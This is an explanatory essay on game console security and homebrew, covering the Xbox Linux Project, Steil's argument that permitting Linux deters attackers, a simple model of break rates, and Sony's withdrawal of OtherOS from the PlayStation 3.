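# Homebrew demand, Sony's removal of OtherOS from the PlayStation 3, and why people attack game consoles

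## What are homebrew, OtherOS and a locked console?

A game console is a computer that runs only the programs its maker has approved. The hardware inside a PlayStation or an Xbox could run other software, and some owners want it to. Hobbyists write their own games, media players and file servers for consoles. This software, which runs without the maker's licence, is called homebrew. Console makers have mostly tried to block it, but Sony partly allowed it on the PlayStation 3. From 2006 to 2010, a feature called OtherOS let owners install Linux, a free operating system, alongside Sony's own.

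Some console hackers think this exception protected the machine. They argue that the most skilled attackers have little reason to attack a console that already runs Linux, and point out that the PlayStation 3 lasted about four years but was hacked within months of Sony's withdrawing OtherOS. In a filing to the U.S. Copyright Office, Sony Computer Entertainment America (2012) instead said that hackers got in through OtherOS while Sony was still offering it, and that Sony withdrew it for that reason.

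### Why makers lock consoles

The first successful cartridge console had no lock. Atari sold its Video Computer System from 1977 for $199, a little more than it cost to make, and made its money on $30 cartridges that cost less than $10 each. In 1979 several of its programmers left to found Activision, which sold cartridges for Atari's console and paid Atari nothing. Atari sued repeatedly. According to *PONG*, the chapter on video games in the book *Invisible Engines*, Nintendo found a lasting solution in the 1980s by putting an authentication chip in every cartridge. Without the chip, a cartridge could not reach the console's circuits. Nintendo could then choose who published for its machine, limit how many games each publisher released, and charge a 20 percent royalty on sales. It sold the console at an operating loss.

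Most of the industry has worked roughly this way since. A low console price brings in buyers, and the people who value the machine most end up paying the most, because they buy the most games. 3DO tried the reverse. It charged developers about a fifth of the usual royalty and left other manufacturers to build and sell its console, which they priced at $700 when rival machines cost $150 to $200. Few people bought it, few developers wrote games for it, and 3DO gave up on consoles in 1996.

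Console makers can lose a lot of money on hardware. When the PlayStation 3 came out, analysts at the firm iSuppli took one apart, priced the components and concluded that Sony was losing at least $240 on each console, Fortune (2006) reported. That is an outside estimate, but Microsoft's own head of Xbox business development testified in a lawsuit between Epic and Apple that "we sell the consoles at a loss," as Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms it doesn't make money off Xbox console sales* reported. Phil Spencer, then in charge of Microsoft's games business, put the subsidy at $100 to $200 per console in an interview quoted in GamesRadar's *Unlike PlayStation and Nintendo, Xbox still loses money*.

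If a console maker earns $12 on each game, which is Nintendo's old 20 percent on a $60 title, it has to sell an owner twenty games to recover $240. Someone who buys the console to run Linux may never buy a game.

*Freeing the Xbox*, a 2006 blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy, gives two reasons for Microsoft's lock on the original Xbox: to stop copied games, and to stop lawful software such as Linux from undermining the subsidy. In the comments, a Microsoft employee speaking for himself defended the second reason, arguing that without the lock Microsoft would have less cause to subsidise the Xbox and its price would rise to about that of an ordinary computer. Another reader doubted that there were enough Linux hobbyists to matter. Sony's figures for the PlayStation 3 support that doubt. The company estimated that fewer than 2,000 people ever used OtherOS. Even if none of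 them had bought a game, a loss of $240 on each console would have totalled about half a million dollars, on a product that sold more than 60 million units.

The subsidy is also shrinking. Sony no longer wants to take heavy losses on hardware (Lowry, 2026, *PlayStation maker Sony wants to avoid selling hardware "at significant losses"*). Price rises have brought the Xbox Series X to $800 and the PlayStation 5 Pro to $900, according to Tom's Hardware's *Console market craters as Xbox sales crash 33%*. At those prices, a console is a much less tempting way to get a cheap Linux computer than it was in 2006.

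Copying is the bigger worry, with or without the subsidy. A large game can cost tens of millions of dollars to make, and publishers prefer machines that won't run unpaid copies. Makers also cite cheating. Sony argued in its filing that people with modified consoles can alter networked games and spoil them for players with unmodified ones, though it offered no figures.

### How the lock works

The basic tool for locking a console is signed code. When a publisher finishes a PlayStation 3 game, it sends the game to Sony, which tests it, looks for anything harmful, and then adds a digital signature, which is a number computed from the game's contents with a secret key that only Sony holds. The console can check the signature with a matching key that need not be secret. If anyone changes even one byte of the game, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can compute a new signature that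 passes.

This works only if the checking program is itself genuine, since an attacker who could replace it would use one that skips the check. Consoles therefore check their software in a chain as they start up. On the PlayStation 3, the first program to run after power-on, the bootloader, checks the next piece of the firmware (Sony's system software). That piece checks the one after it, and so on until the complete firmware is running and can check games. If any check fails, the process normally stops.

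The chain has to begin with code that no earlier program checks. Designers usually put this code into the chip at the factory in a form that nobody can rewrite, which protects it from tampering but also prevents the maker from repairing it. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* describes an attack on this code that came more than a decade after the console's release. The hacker briefly dropped the processor's voltage at two precise moments, which made the processor skip part of its own protection.

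Some consoles also have a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating system and controls which memory and devices the operating system can use. Operating systems and games are large and contain mistakes, so the hypervisor is partly meant to limit what an attacker can do after taking over one of them. On the PlayStation 3, OtherOS also depended on the hypervisor. Linux could use most of the main processor, but the hypervisor blocked its access to the graphics chip and the memory that held Sony's secrets.

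Makers repair flaws by releasing new firmware. Sony did so about once a month for the PlayStation 3, often in a hurry when security was at stake. An owner can decline an update, but the maker runs the servers for online play and its shop, and can block any console with old firmware. New games may also require a recent version. Sony used this power on 1 April 2010 with update 3.21, which removed OtherOS. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost access to the PlayStation Network. This pressure works only on people who want to be online. A console that stays offline keeps its old firmware and its flaws, and Sony acknowledged in 2012 that hackers were still using such consoles.

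### Linux, homebrew and copied games

People had over 145 million Wiis, Xbox 360s and PlayStation 3s in their homes by the end of 2010, according to *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by bushing, marcan and sven (2010), members of the hacker group fail0verflow. They advised owners who didn't care for games to "hack them to make them run your own code". Owners who try this want different things from it.

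Some people want to run Linux on a console so that they can use it as a general-purpose computer. The original Xbox was a decent PC for $149, and researchers later connected PlayStation 3s to make cheap supercomputers. Others are content with the console as it is and want to write or use homebrew on it. One website listed more than 450 homebrew programs for the Wii, according to evidence the U.S. Copyright Office summarised in 2012. Other people want to play copied games without paying, which they can do without programming skill by using a method somebody else has found.

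*17 Mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) explains that Microsoft meant to stop all of them with one security system. Steil belonged to the Xbox Linux Project, a group that set out to run Linux on the machine. Before the Xbox starts a program, the core of its operating system checks that the program has a valid signature and is on the kind of disc it is supposed to be on. If someone burns Linux or a hobbyist's chess program to a disc at home, the Xbox won't start it because it lacks a valid signature. An exact copy of a game from a shop includes the valid signature, but the Xbox won't start it from a home-burned disc because that is the wrong kind of disc.

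But the same software runs both tests, so anyone who can alter it can turn off both. Modchip sellers did this with small add-on chips that changed the Xbox's system software to accept both invalid signatures and home-burned discs. With such a chip fitted, all three discs start, though the person who discovered how to alter the software may have cared only about Linux.

Hackers can try to enable homebrew without enabling piracy. The Xbox Linux Project had a working exploit (a method that uses a flaw to make a device do what its maker meant to prevent) in January 2003, but held it back for half a year while looking for a way to allow Linux and homebrew but not copied games. It also contacted Microsoft, which did not respond. In July it published the exploit in a deliberately obscured form, with extra code to block other uses, though it expected others to remove the restrictions eventually.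 The same problem arose with the PlayStation 3 in 2010. Fail0verflow wanted its work on Sony's signing key to bring Linux to every PlayStation 3, and Engadget's *Hackers claim discovery of PS3 'private key,' enabling unauthorized code* noted at once that it might enable piracy too.

When the Copyright Office considered whether American law should let owners break console locks to run lawful software, it concluded that a console's code, once altered, "does not discriminate between lawful and unlawful content". Console makers and their allies supplied most of the evidence, including hacking packages bundled with tools for playing copied games. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital-rights group that had asked for the exemption, replied that playing copies took several additional steps, but it offered few facts to counter the makers' examples. It seems that an exploit made for Linux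 usually ends up being used for piracy as well, sometimes after a delay that its developers deliberately built in.

### What counts as a break

A method for playing copied games, however, may be useless for running Linux. The Xbox 360's disc drive, for example, had its own firmware, which reported whether a disc was an original. Hackers rewrote this firmware to report copies as originals, and the copied games ran because they still had Microsoft's valid signatures. Homebrew had no signature, so it could not run until a later attack that used a modified version of the game *King Kong*. The timeline in the slides for fail0verflow's talk, *Console Hacking 2010* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2010), places the drive hack before the *King Kong* hack.

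How long a console lasted depends on whether you measure to its *break* or its *piracy break*. A break is the first public method of running unsigned code outside any area the maker has opened. Linux under OtherOS was not a break, because Sony had opened that area itself. A piracy break is the first public method of running copied games. On the Xbox 360, the piracy break came first.

What counts as breaking the console matters to the dispute over the PlayStation 3. In early 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had got past the hypervisor, starting from Linux under OtherOS. Sony removed OtherOS that April, and the tools for playing copied games came later. The console was therefore broken before the removal if Hotz's attack counts as the break, but after it if the break is dated from the first copied games.

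## Why would allowing Linux protect a console, and who first said so?

The argument comes from people who attacked the original Xbox. In his 2005 paper on its security, Steil observed that people who wanted Linux, people who wanted homebrew and people who wanted copied games had little in common. But Microsoft had locked out all three groups with the same system, so "3 times more attackers have a single security system to hack".

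Steil granted that a single lock is simpler and leaves fewer points to attack. But it also lets each group use whatever the others find. Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, built a device to record the traffic between the Xbox's chips and recovered a secret key from it. Modchips followed, and they worked equally well for Linux users and people with copied games. Microsoft then changed the key and threw away thousands of chips that held the old one. Members of the Xbox Linux Project extracted the new secret code within two weeks after the first new consoles appeared.

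Two of the seventeen mistakes in Steil's paper concern this problem. Mistake 6 is using one security system for different purposes. Steil advised makers to find out who their attackers are and what they want, and to give each group as much of that as they can without harming themselves. Mistake 17 is refusing to talk. Steil argued that people who want Linux don't set out to hurt the company, but they may not care about the same things, and what they publish can hurt it anyway. He suggested that the maker offer to loosen the restrictions for them in exchange for keeping their findings private.

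Steil based his argument on a comparison of the Xbox, the PlayStation 2 and Nintendo's GameCube. The Xbox was hacked first and ended up with the most known ways to break its security. Sony officially supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and by Steil's account no Linux hackers attacked it, which gave Sony more time. "When you are fair, people don't fight you," he wrote. Elsewhere in the paper he allowed that the Xbox may just have had the weakest security of the three. That is easy to believe, since most of the other fifteen mistakes he lists are engineering errors. For example, Microsoft built in a check for altered start-up code, but it caught nothing. The GameCube also weakens his argument, because it outlasted the Xbox without official Linux.

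### Asking Microsoft to sign Linux

Steil's own project had asked Microsoft to permit Linux in 2003, without success. Steil says in *Running Linux on the Xbox* that work on bringing Linux to the console began in May 2002 and that it showed the first signs of working three months later. In the meantime, an anonymous donor had offered a $200,000 prize for getting Linux to run on the Xbox. *$200k prize offered for getting Linux to run on Xbox* (2002) records that Steil vouched for the donor as "known to the project leaders and well-respected".

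The donor turned out to be Michael Robertson, the head of Lindows, which sold a version of Linux that looked and felt like Windows. Game Developer's *Anonymous Backer Of Xbox Hacker Contest Steps Forward* (2003) noted that his company was then fighting Microsoft in court over the Windows trademark. Robertson denied having a business reason. In *Lindows CEO funds Xbox hacking contest* (2003), he compared a locked console to a car whose maker tells the buyer which brand of petrol to use.

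Half of the prize, $100,000, was for running Linux on an Xbox by any means, and hackers soon managed that with modchips. The other $100,000 was for running it on an unmodified Xbox. Nobody had done so by the end of 2002, so the organisers extended the deadline by a year. One group of volunteers, Operation Project X, tried to compute Microsoft's 2048-bit signing key by brute force, according to an old announcement that a reader posted under Hackaday's *PS3 hacking start to finish* (2010). They had no realistic chance, but if they had found the key, anyone could have used it to re-sign games to run from home-burned discs. The Linux prize therefore offered people money to look for things that pirates could use.

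A much easier way to put Linux on an unmodified Xbox was for Microsoft to sign it. In February 2003 the project asked for this in an open letter, and pointed out that Microsoft could then claim the second half of the prize itself. Becker (2003) reported the exchange in *Xbox Linux group seeks Microsoft seal*. The letter complained that users had to open their consoles and fit extra circuitry, and that Microsoft was creating a second monopoly. A Microsoft representative replied that the Xbox's design protected the intellectual property of game developers. In Becker's account, neither side suggested that signing Linux might make the Xbox more secure. The project said it asked Microsoft three times in all. According to Neowin's *Xbox Linux team issues EU antitrust plea*, it also took its complaint to the European Commission.

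By the time of the open letter, the project already had another way into the Xbox. Flaws in how some games handled saved games let a doctored save file on a USB memory stick start other software. By Steil's account, the project held this exploit back from January to July 2003. But on 29 March a hacker using the name Habibi-Xbox published a savegame exploit for a James Bond game. Andy Green, one of the project's founders, confirmed that it worked, according to a CNET report reproduced in MI6 Headquarters' *Hacker cracks $100,000 Xbox challenge* (2003). A reader on Slashdot (2003) complained in April that it worked only for Linux and would not start other games or a homebrew media player.

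The release on 4 July involved a different flaw, in the Dashboard, the menu program that starts when the Xbox has no disc in it. The flaw let owners start Linux without loading a saved game every time. Free-X, the group that found it, offered to shelve the exploit if Microsoft signed a Linux loader, a small program that starts Linux. Otherwise it would publish the exploit within weeks, according to Boing Boing's *Xbox hackers threaten to release keys unless MSFT ships Xbox Linux* (2003). Neowin's *Xbox Security Researchers Post Public Letter* gives the full list of demands, which also included technical documentation, protection from prosecution and a refund of costs.

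Microsoft did not negotiate. Free-X said a representative had agreed to a meeting and then cancelled it at the last minute. The group published on a day that Esser (2003) called "the day of the XBOX Independence" in *XBOX Dashboard local vulnerability*. Esser's demonstration code started Linux and would not run copied games, but he told readers that changing it to run them was "not very hard". Microsoft threatened legal action.

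On the same day, Free-X made a version of the security argument. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Group releases Xbox exploit amid MS prosecution threats*, the group said that if Microsoft had signed Linux, it would have been possible to prevent the use of pirated software. Free-X was referring to one exploit, which it already had and would have kept quiet about. Two years later, Steil argued more generally that if the maker allows Linux from the start, the people who want it have no reason to look for an exploit.

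### Was it extortion?

Many people at the time thought that Free-X was simply blackmailing Microsoft. A week before the release, Linux.com ran the headline *Xbox hackers attempt to blackmail Microsoft* (2003). Free-X objected that it had made every effort to contact the company, but The Register's *Hacker group releases software-only Xbox mod details* pointed out that blackmailers generally do make contact, usually with a list of demands.

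Isolani's *Xbox Independance Day* (2003), a blog post written on the day of the release, took a kinder view of the hackers. It praised them for offering to hand over all their research, waiting a month for an answer, and passing up a $100,000 prize that they would certainly have won. I would not put much weight on the prize, since Habibi-Xbox had produced an exploit in March and Green had already said that it would qualify for some or all of the money.

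Security researchers often warn a company privately before they publish, so it can repair the flaw. Free-X wanted a change to the product and a refund in return for its silence, which is close to extortion in the ordinary sense. It is also very nearly the trade recommended under mistake 17, described from the maker's side. This affects when a maker should permit Linux, though it doesn't show whether permitting it makes a console safer. A company that offers Linux at launch removes a reason to attack. If it gives in only after a threat, the next group with an exploit has a reason to try the same thing.

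The Register also argued that Microsoft never had much of a choice, because some less scrupulous group would have found the flaw anyway. In that case, silence would only have caused a delay, unless Microsoft used the time to repair the flaw. Steil says that the Xbox Linux Project wanted to help Microsoft close the holes quietly, while Microsoft worked on a way to let Linux and homebrew run.

Something like the first half of that bargain happened with the next console, the Xbox 360. Hackers found a flaw in its hypervisor, told Microsoft, and published only after the company had fixed it, in February 2007. Later that year Huang and Felix Domke, who had done most of the work on the Xbox 360, spoke at a Microsoft security event, and Steil went with them. In a comment under bunnie studios' *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft* (2007), Huang wrote that they had urged Microsoft's security designers to split the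 next console's protection into separate modules for piracy, cheating and code signing, so that homebrew could run without allowing copied games. He also warned that hackers would attack every new generation until Microsoft provided a signing key for homebrew.

Many readers called Huang a traitor for helping to close a hole that could be used to run Linux. Their reaction points to a practical problem for mistake 17, because a console maker can reach an agreement with the hackers it talks to, but those hackers can't promise anything on behalf of the others.

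### "Linux is inevitable"

In December 2007 Steil and Domke (2007), in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, presented the Xbox 360 hack to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Berlin. Steil used his part of the talk to argue that "Linux is inevitable": if a maker locks a device, somebody will eventually hack it to run Linux or homebrew. He backed this up with a table of twelve devices, which he reprinted in a blog post, *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010). These are its game consoles, as they stood in 2007:

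| Console | Year | Time to hack | Motive | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | unknown | piracy | none |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew | piracy |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | homebrew | piracy |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | homebrew | piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew | leaked keys |
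| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | not yet | | |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux | piracy |

Steil concluded that devices with better security generally took longer to hack, and that the hackers wanted Linux or homebrew, with piracy following as a side effect. Readers of the blog post disputed his list of motives, and his own entry for the PlayStation 2 doesn't fit it.

He saw two exceptions to the pattern, the GameCube and the PlayStation 3. The GameCube had a weak lock but lasted a year. He thought this was because the more powerful Xbox came out at about the same time, and hackers neglected the GameCube until they had finished with the Xbox. On the PlayStation 3, he thought OtherOS had removed the motive for hacking. Both explanations assume that a console's survival depends on how many capable people are trying to break it, as well as on the lock. But the GameCube also shows that hackers can stay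 away for reasons unrelated to Linux.

The entry "Not yet" meant little in 2007, because the PlayStation 3 was only about a year old and the GameCube and the Xbox 360 had both lasted that long without official Linux. In 2010 Steil changed the entry to four years, a far more impressive result. He had written in 2005 that Linux support delayed the hacking of the PlayStation 2. Now he went further, saying that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody hacked "at all".

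The same post describes the first product for playing copied games on the PlayStation 3, which fits this argument badly. It came from a company that sold it commercially, and Steil acknowledged that piracy seemed, for the first time, to be a key motive. He suggested that the removal of OtherOS might have been another motive, and that earlier work by George Hotz might have helped.

Domke defended the argument in the comments. He wrote that by allowing homebrew, "you can avoid a lot of 'hack momentum'", which a maker creates as soon as it restricts homebrew. He pointed out that people were still working on the PlayStation 3 although they could already play copied games on it. If they had only wanted piracy, they would have stopped.

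On 29 December 2010, fail0verflow showed Steil's table at the same conference and changed the PlayStation 3's row. In the Chaos Communication Congress slides, "not yet" becomes "4 years", then the words "hacked after it was closed" appear, followed by a new figure, "12 months". That last figure counts from when Sony closed the console to Linux. By that measure, the PlayStation 3 lasted no longer than the GameCube or the Xbox 360. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported fail0verflow's view that the console had stayed secure for so long only because Sony let people run Linux.

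The slide doesn't give the two dates behind the twelve months. The count can't start when Sony removed OtherOS from existing consoles, because that was in April 2010, only eight months before the talk. September 2009, when Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS, to August 2010, when the commercial piracy device appeared, fits much better. But owners of the older model still had Linux for more than half of that period. Leaving out the first three years also assumes much of what fail0verflow wanted to show, because it treats them as time when nobody was seriously trying to hack the console.

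### What has to be true

Put together, the argument from Steil, Huang and fail0verflow has five premises:

1. Some of the most skilled attackers want only a legitimate use, such as Linux.
2. The maker can offer that use in a form that satisfies them.
3. Once they have it, they stop attacking.
4. Pirates would otherwise have used their work, and could not easily have replaced it.
5. The opening helps the remaining attackers less than the loss of the skilled group hurts them.

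The Xbox Linux Project is good evidence that such attackers exist. After the Dashboard exploit, its members built an installer that altered the Xbox to accept programs with either Microsoft's signature or their own. They kept their signing key secret so that other people could not easily use the installer for copied games. This took a fair amount of extra work, since they could have published the exploit as it was. The people who wrote the savegame and Dashboard exploits later gave a joint talk, *Xbox Software Hacking*, with the installer's designers, Jilli, Hucek and colleagues, so the people who asked Microsoft for Linux were largely the same people who could break the Xbox.

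It is less clear whether Microsoft could have satisfied them safely. Free-X said that a signed loader would not let the Xbox run copied games, but the original Xbox had no hypervisor to confine Linux. Steil describes hackers using Linux to put an old, vulnerable version of the Dashboard back on the hard disk after Microsoft had replaced it. A signed loader might have let anyone do this without an exploit. The PlayStation 3 was better protected because its hypervisor could restrict what Linux did.

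But restrictions leave some people unsatisfied. One reader of the Princeton CITP post on the Xbox asked what happens to somebody who wants to port a different free operating system, or write a new one. On the PlayStation 3, the hypervisor denied Linux access to the graphics chip, and fail0verflow's timeline includes an exploit that gained access to it from OtherOS. At least one hacker evidently still had a motive to attack the console, although Steil thought the restricted version of Linux had been enough to remove that motive.

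Whether hackers stop once they are satisfied depends partly on their character. The same Princeton reader complained that the Xbox Linux team, once inside, had become "defenders instead of attackers", which is what a console maker would hope for. But Huang described himself and his colleagues as locksmiths who love locks. Someone who attacks consoles because the security is interesting won't lose interest when the maker supplies Linux, and may even find Linux a convenient place to start an attack.

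The idea that pirates depend on hobbyists has better support. On the Wii, according to fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, people interested in piracy were "riding on the coattails of homebrew" from early on. Domke gave an economic reason for this. Hacking a new device takes luck as well as money, and a company has little reason to invest before anyone knows whether it can succeed. Once a hobbyist has shown that it can, selling a product based on the result is much safer.

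Another comment under the Princeton post describes a similar case, the iOpener, a $99 internet terminal that its maker, NetPliance, sold far below cost in the hope of earning money from subscriptions. The first people to put Linux or Windows on it had to solder in a connector for a hard disk. NetPliance kept blocking their methods and they kept finding new ones, until an owner could convert the machine over the web without opening it. A few skilled people had made the hack available to everybody. This case can't show whether someone else would have done the work without them. The Register thought so about the Xbox, and the commercial PlayStation 3 device suggests the same.

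The last premise concerns the attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can feed input to a system or run code on it. OtherOS let any owner run any code directly above the hypervisor, and Hotz started his attack from there. Steil didn't address this risk in his 2005 paper. He advised giving each group whatever does the maker no harm, but a maker may not know in advance whether a feature is harmless.

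### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show how much depends on the last two premises. Suppose three groups are attacking a console independently, and each breaks it at a constant rate of 0.25 per year. Any one of them alone would take four years on average. Together their rate is 0.75 per year, so the average wait for the first break is 1 ÷ 0.75 years, or 16 months.

If the maker permits Linux, one group stops attacking the console. The remaining rate is 0.50 per year, and the average wait rises by eight months to 24 months. This is the simplest form of Steil's 2005 argument.

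If the opening also makes the other two groups 50 percent more effective, their rates rise to 0.375 each. The total returns to 0.75 and the wait to 16 months, so the maker gains nothing.

The groups may not be equally good, however. If the Linux group accounted for 0.60 of the original 0.75, its departure would cut the rate to 0.15 and raise the average wait to 80 months, or nearly seven years. The Xbox Linux Project got through Microsoft's replacement chip quickly, which suggests that a hobbyist group can be this dominant, although that is only one case.

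In general, if the departing group held a share *s* of the total rate, and the opening raises everyone else's rate by a fraction *k*, the maker gains only if (1 − *s*)(1 + *k*) is less than 1. With three equal groups, *k* must stay below 0.5. If the Linux group held 80 percent, the others would have to become five times as effective before the opening did any harm. So who the best attackers are matters more than how many groups there are.

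The example leaves out the sharing that Steil emphasised. If the two remaining groups had been relying on the Linux group's publications, they would slow down when it left. A 20 percent fall in their rates would lengthen the wait from 24 months to 30. The example also assumes constant rates, which is unrealistic because attackers learn and makers repair flaws. Fail0verflow relies on the same simplification, since restarting the clock when Sony closed the console makes sense only if attackers had learned nothing useful in the years before.

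We also can't tell from a long wait which explanation is right. If no group leaves but the lock is three times as hard to break, the total rate falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the average wait is four years, about as long as the PlayStation 3 lasted. A console could last four years by luck, too. The chance is 5 percent with all three equal groups attacking at the original rates, 14 percent with one of them gone, and 55 percent with a dominant group gone.

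None of these cases is enough to support Steil's later claim that nobody would ever have hacked a PlayStation 3 with OtherOS. For that to be true, the remaining rate of breaks would have to be zero, or so low that the console became obsolete before anyone broke it. At 0.15 per year, the chance of a break within ten years is still 78 percent.

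## What did OtherOS allow, and why did Sony withdraw it?

Steil thought OtherOS gave Linux users enough to keep them from attacking the PlayStation 3. For more than three years, Sony let owners turn the console into a fairly ordinary Linux computer, apart from its graphics. It then withdrew the feature, first from a new, cheaper model and later from consoles people already owned.

### What owners could do with it

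To install Linux, an owner went to the console's settings menu, set aside part of the hard disk and copied Linux onto it. The console ran one system at a time, so switching between Linux and games meant restarting. Sony's website linked to four existing versions of Linux (Yellow Dog, openSUSE, Fedora and Ubuntu) rather than offering one written by Sony. A Sony engineer, Geoff Levand, maintained the parts of Linux that dealt with the console's hardware.

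The main attraction was the Cell processor, which Sony had developed with IBM and Toshiba. It combined one general-purpose core with several smaller cores built for fast arithmetic. Linux could use the general-purpose core at full speed and six of the console's seven available small cores, with the seventh reserved for Sony's own system.

Lawson (2010) noted in *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked* that the hypervisor did not let Linux use the graphics chip. Linux could still show a picture on the television, but the main processor had to draw it, which ruled out most demanding 3D games. The console also had only 256 megabytes of main memory. A commenter on Moody's *Game Over For Sony and Open Source?*, a September 2009 Slashdot post, had found Linux on the PlayStation 3 so slow and awkward that he put a PC in the room instead. Another pointed out that researchers doing heavy calculations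 didn't need the graphics chip.

Hobbyists who wanted to write games needed the graphics chip. Some found a way to use a few of its 3D functions from Linux, but Sony blocked that method with firmware 2.10. OtherOS therefore suited people who wanted a cheap, fast machine for calculations better than people who wanted to write games.

### Who used it

Most of what is known about OtherOS users comes from the lawsuit that followed its removal. Anthony Ventura and four other owners collected press reports of universities and government agencies that had linked consoles into clusters in their *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014). Frank Mueller, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, connected eight consoles in early 2007. That summer Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, used 16 to simulate large black holes swallowing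 smaller objects, with help from a Sony donation.

The biggest user was the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York. It had 336 consoles running Linux and ordered about 1,700 more, for uses that included processing radar images. According to its purchasing document, a server with two Cell processors could cost up to $8,000, while two PlayStation 3s cost about $600. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used 40 consoles to guess passwords in child exploitation cases. An agency official said each console could try 25,000 passwords a second, compared with 17,000 for a $3,500 Dell server.

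Sony helped some of these users directly. In 2006 it paid Terra Soft, the Colorado company behind Yellow Dog Linux, to build a supercomputing centre for university researchers. Sony had planned to send 480 pre-production consoles, but its head office worried that their firmware was less secure than that of finished ones. So Terra Soft had to wait for finished consoles, which were then scarce. Sony was evidently already thinking about what people might do with Linux on a weakly protected machine.

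Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the hobbyists. Sony's estimate that fewer than 2,000 people ever used OtherOS comes from its 2012 filing opposing a legal right to break console locks. The owners' lawyers had the opposite incentive. In *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2016), they put US sales of the models with OtherOS at about 10 million. They didn't know how many buyers had used the feature or even heard of it, but thought that hundreds of thousands were probably eligible for compensation. That group included people who had never installed Linux, so the number of users could be well above Sony's figure and still far below the lawyers'.

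A few thousand users would be enough to support Steil's argument if they included the few people who could otherwise have broken the console's security. But a physicist using the console to simulate black holes was unlikely to attack it, with or without OtherOS.

### Why Sony offered it

Ken Kutaragi, who ran Sony's games business while it developed the PlayStation 3, wanted people to think of the machine as a computer rather than a games console. "PlayStation 3 is clearly a computer," he told a Japanese website, and he promised that owners could upgrade its parts much as they would a PC's. Phil Harrison, who ran Sony's game studios, said in 2006 that the console would do so much that "we do not need the PC." On this explanation, OtherOS was part of the product's identity and helped justify a launch price of $599 when rival consoles cost much less.

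Sony also needed people to learn to program the Cell. Sony, IBM and Toshiba had committed to spending $400 million over five years on the processor, which worked quite differently from the ones in ordinary computers. The OtherOS website advertised Linux as a complete environment for developing Cell software. Izumi Kawanishi, who headed one of Sony's network software sections, said in May 2006 that he would like individuals as well as licensed studios to make content for the console.

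Another reader of Moody suggested a third explanation, that Sony allowed Linux in order to discourage piracy. The reader called this a cheap way to fight piracy while gaining a little credit with the open-source world. This explanation would suit Steil best, but it was only a guess, and none of the Sony executives quoted in the lawsuit gave security as a reason for offering OtherOS.

If OtherOS did protect the console, Sony may not have intended it to, which would help explain why it gave the feature up so easily. The plaintiffs also say that Sony in effect fired Kutaragi, the feature's most powerful supporter, two weeks after the PlayStation 3 went on sale.

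### The Slim

Sony announced a smaller PlayStation 3, usually called the Slim, on 18 August 2009. It cost $299 and went on sale at the start of September. Sony's press release, *New Slimmer and Lighter PlayStation®3 to Hit Worldwide Market this September* (2009), stated briefly near the end that the new model would focus on games and entertainment, and that users would not be able to install other operating systems.

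A Sony representative soon gave a fuller explanation on a forum for people who ran Linux on the PlayStation 2. The Register's *Sony explains PS3 Slim's loss of Linux option* quoted the post. The representative wrote that whenever Sony changed the console's hardware significantly, it had to update the hypervisor software that let Linux use that hardware, and "this costs SCE" (Sony Computer Entertainment, the games division). The representative said Sony left OtherOS out of the Slim because the console was meant to be cheap, and did not mention security.

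Kai Staats, the former head of Terra Soft, later said that Sony tested Linux with each new firmware version. Nearly every third release still broke something in Linux, he said, and his company had to find a workaround, often with Levand's help.

One of Moody's readers made a rough guess that OtherOS cost Sony less than $800,000 a year, or under five cents per console if Sony sold 16 million a year. That would hardly affect the price of a Slim. But if fewer than 2,000 people were using the feature, $800,000 a year would come to more than $400 per user, so a manager looking for things to cut could reasonably have started with OtherOS.

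The Register also reported speculation that Sony disliked selling consoles at a loss to laboratories that would never buy a game. The plaintiffs repeated this and claimed that Sony had probably lost hundreds of thousands of dollars on the Air Force's cluster alone. But they also cited an estimate that a console selling for $299 cost $348 to make. At $49 per console, the loss on the cluster's 1,700 consoles would be about $83,000.

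Some people already expected the decision to affect security. In the same Slashdot discussion, a reader recalled a console hacker's claim that the PlayStation 3 had been safe from pirates only because it ran Linux. He wondered whether the hobbyists would be content with their older consoles, whether they would try to hack the new one and fail, or whether pirates would break it without their help. Four months later, Hotz attacked an older console that still ran Linux, which was not one of the outcomes the reader had listed.

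### Sony's promises to existing owners

Owners of the older models worried that they would lose Linux too. John Koller, Sony's director of hardware marketing in America, told the website Ars Technica in August 2009 that anyone could change the operating system on a previous model.

On 18 August someone on a mailing list for Cell programmers asked whether the new PS3 Slim really lacked OtherOS. Levand (2009), in *No otheros feature on new PS3 slim?*, confirmed on 22 August that it did and added that Sony was "committed to continue the support for previously sold models". He wrote that future firmware would not disable the feature.

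He repeated this word for word on 10 February 2010 (Levand, 2010, *ps3 slim*), about two weeks after Hotz published his exploit. On 27 February he was more guarded, saying that he could really only give technical support and that "SCE management" had supplied the text. The promise therefore came from the company, though perhaps nobody had reviewed it since the previous summer.

Sony announced the removal a month later. When an OtherOS user asked Levand for a comment, he sent what he labelled an automated mail (Levand, 2010, again in *ps3 slim*). In it, he directed questions about firmware to customer support, apologised that he would be on vacation in Mexico for a while, and linked to some photographs.

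### How Hotz got past the hypervisor

Hotz was already known for hacking iPhones. According to New Atlas, he announced on 26 December 2009 that the PlayStation 3 was his next target and called it a prime example of how to do security. Whether he was after the challenge or reacting to the Slim is disputed. About four weeks later he reported that he could read and write all of the console's memory. On 26 January he released the code, hoping to "ignite the PS3 scene" (GamesIndustry.biz, *Hotz releases PlayStation 3 hack*).

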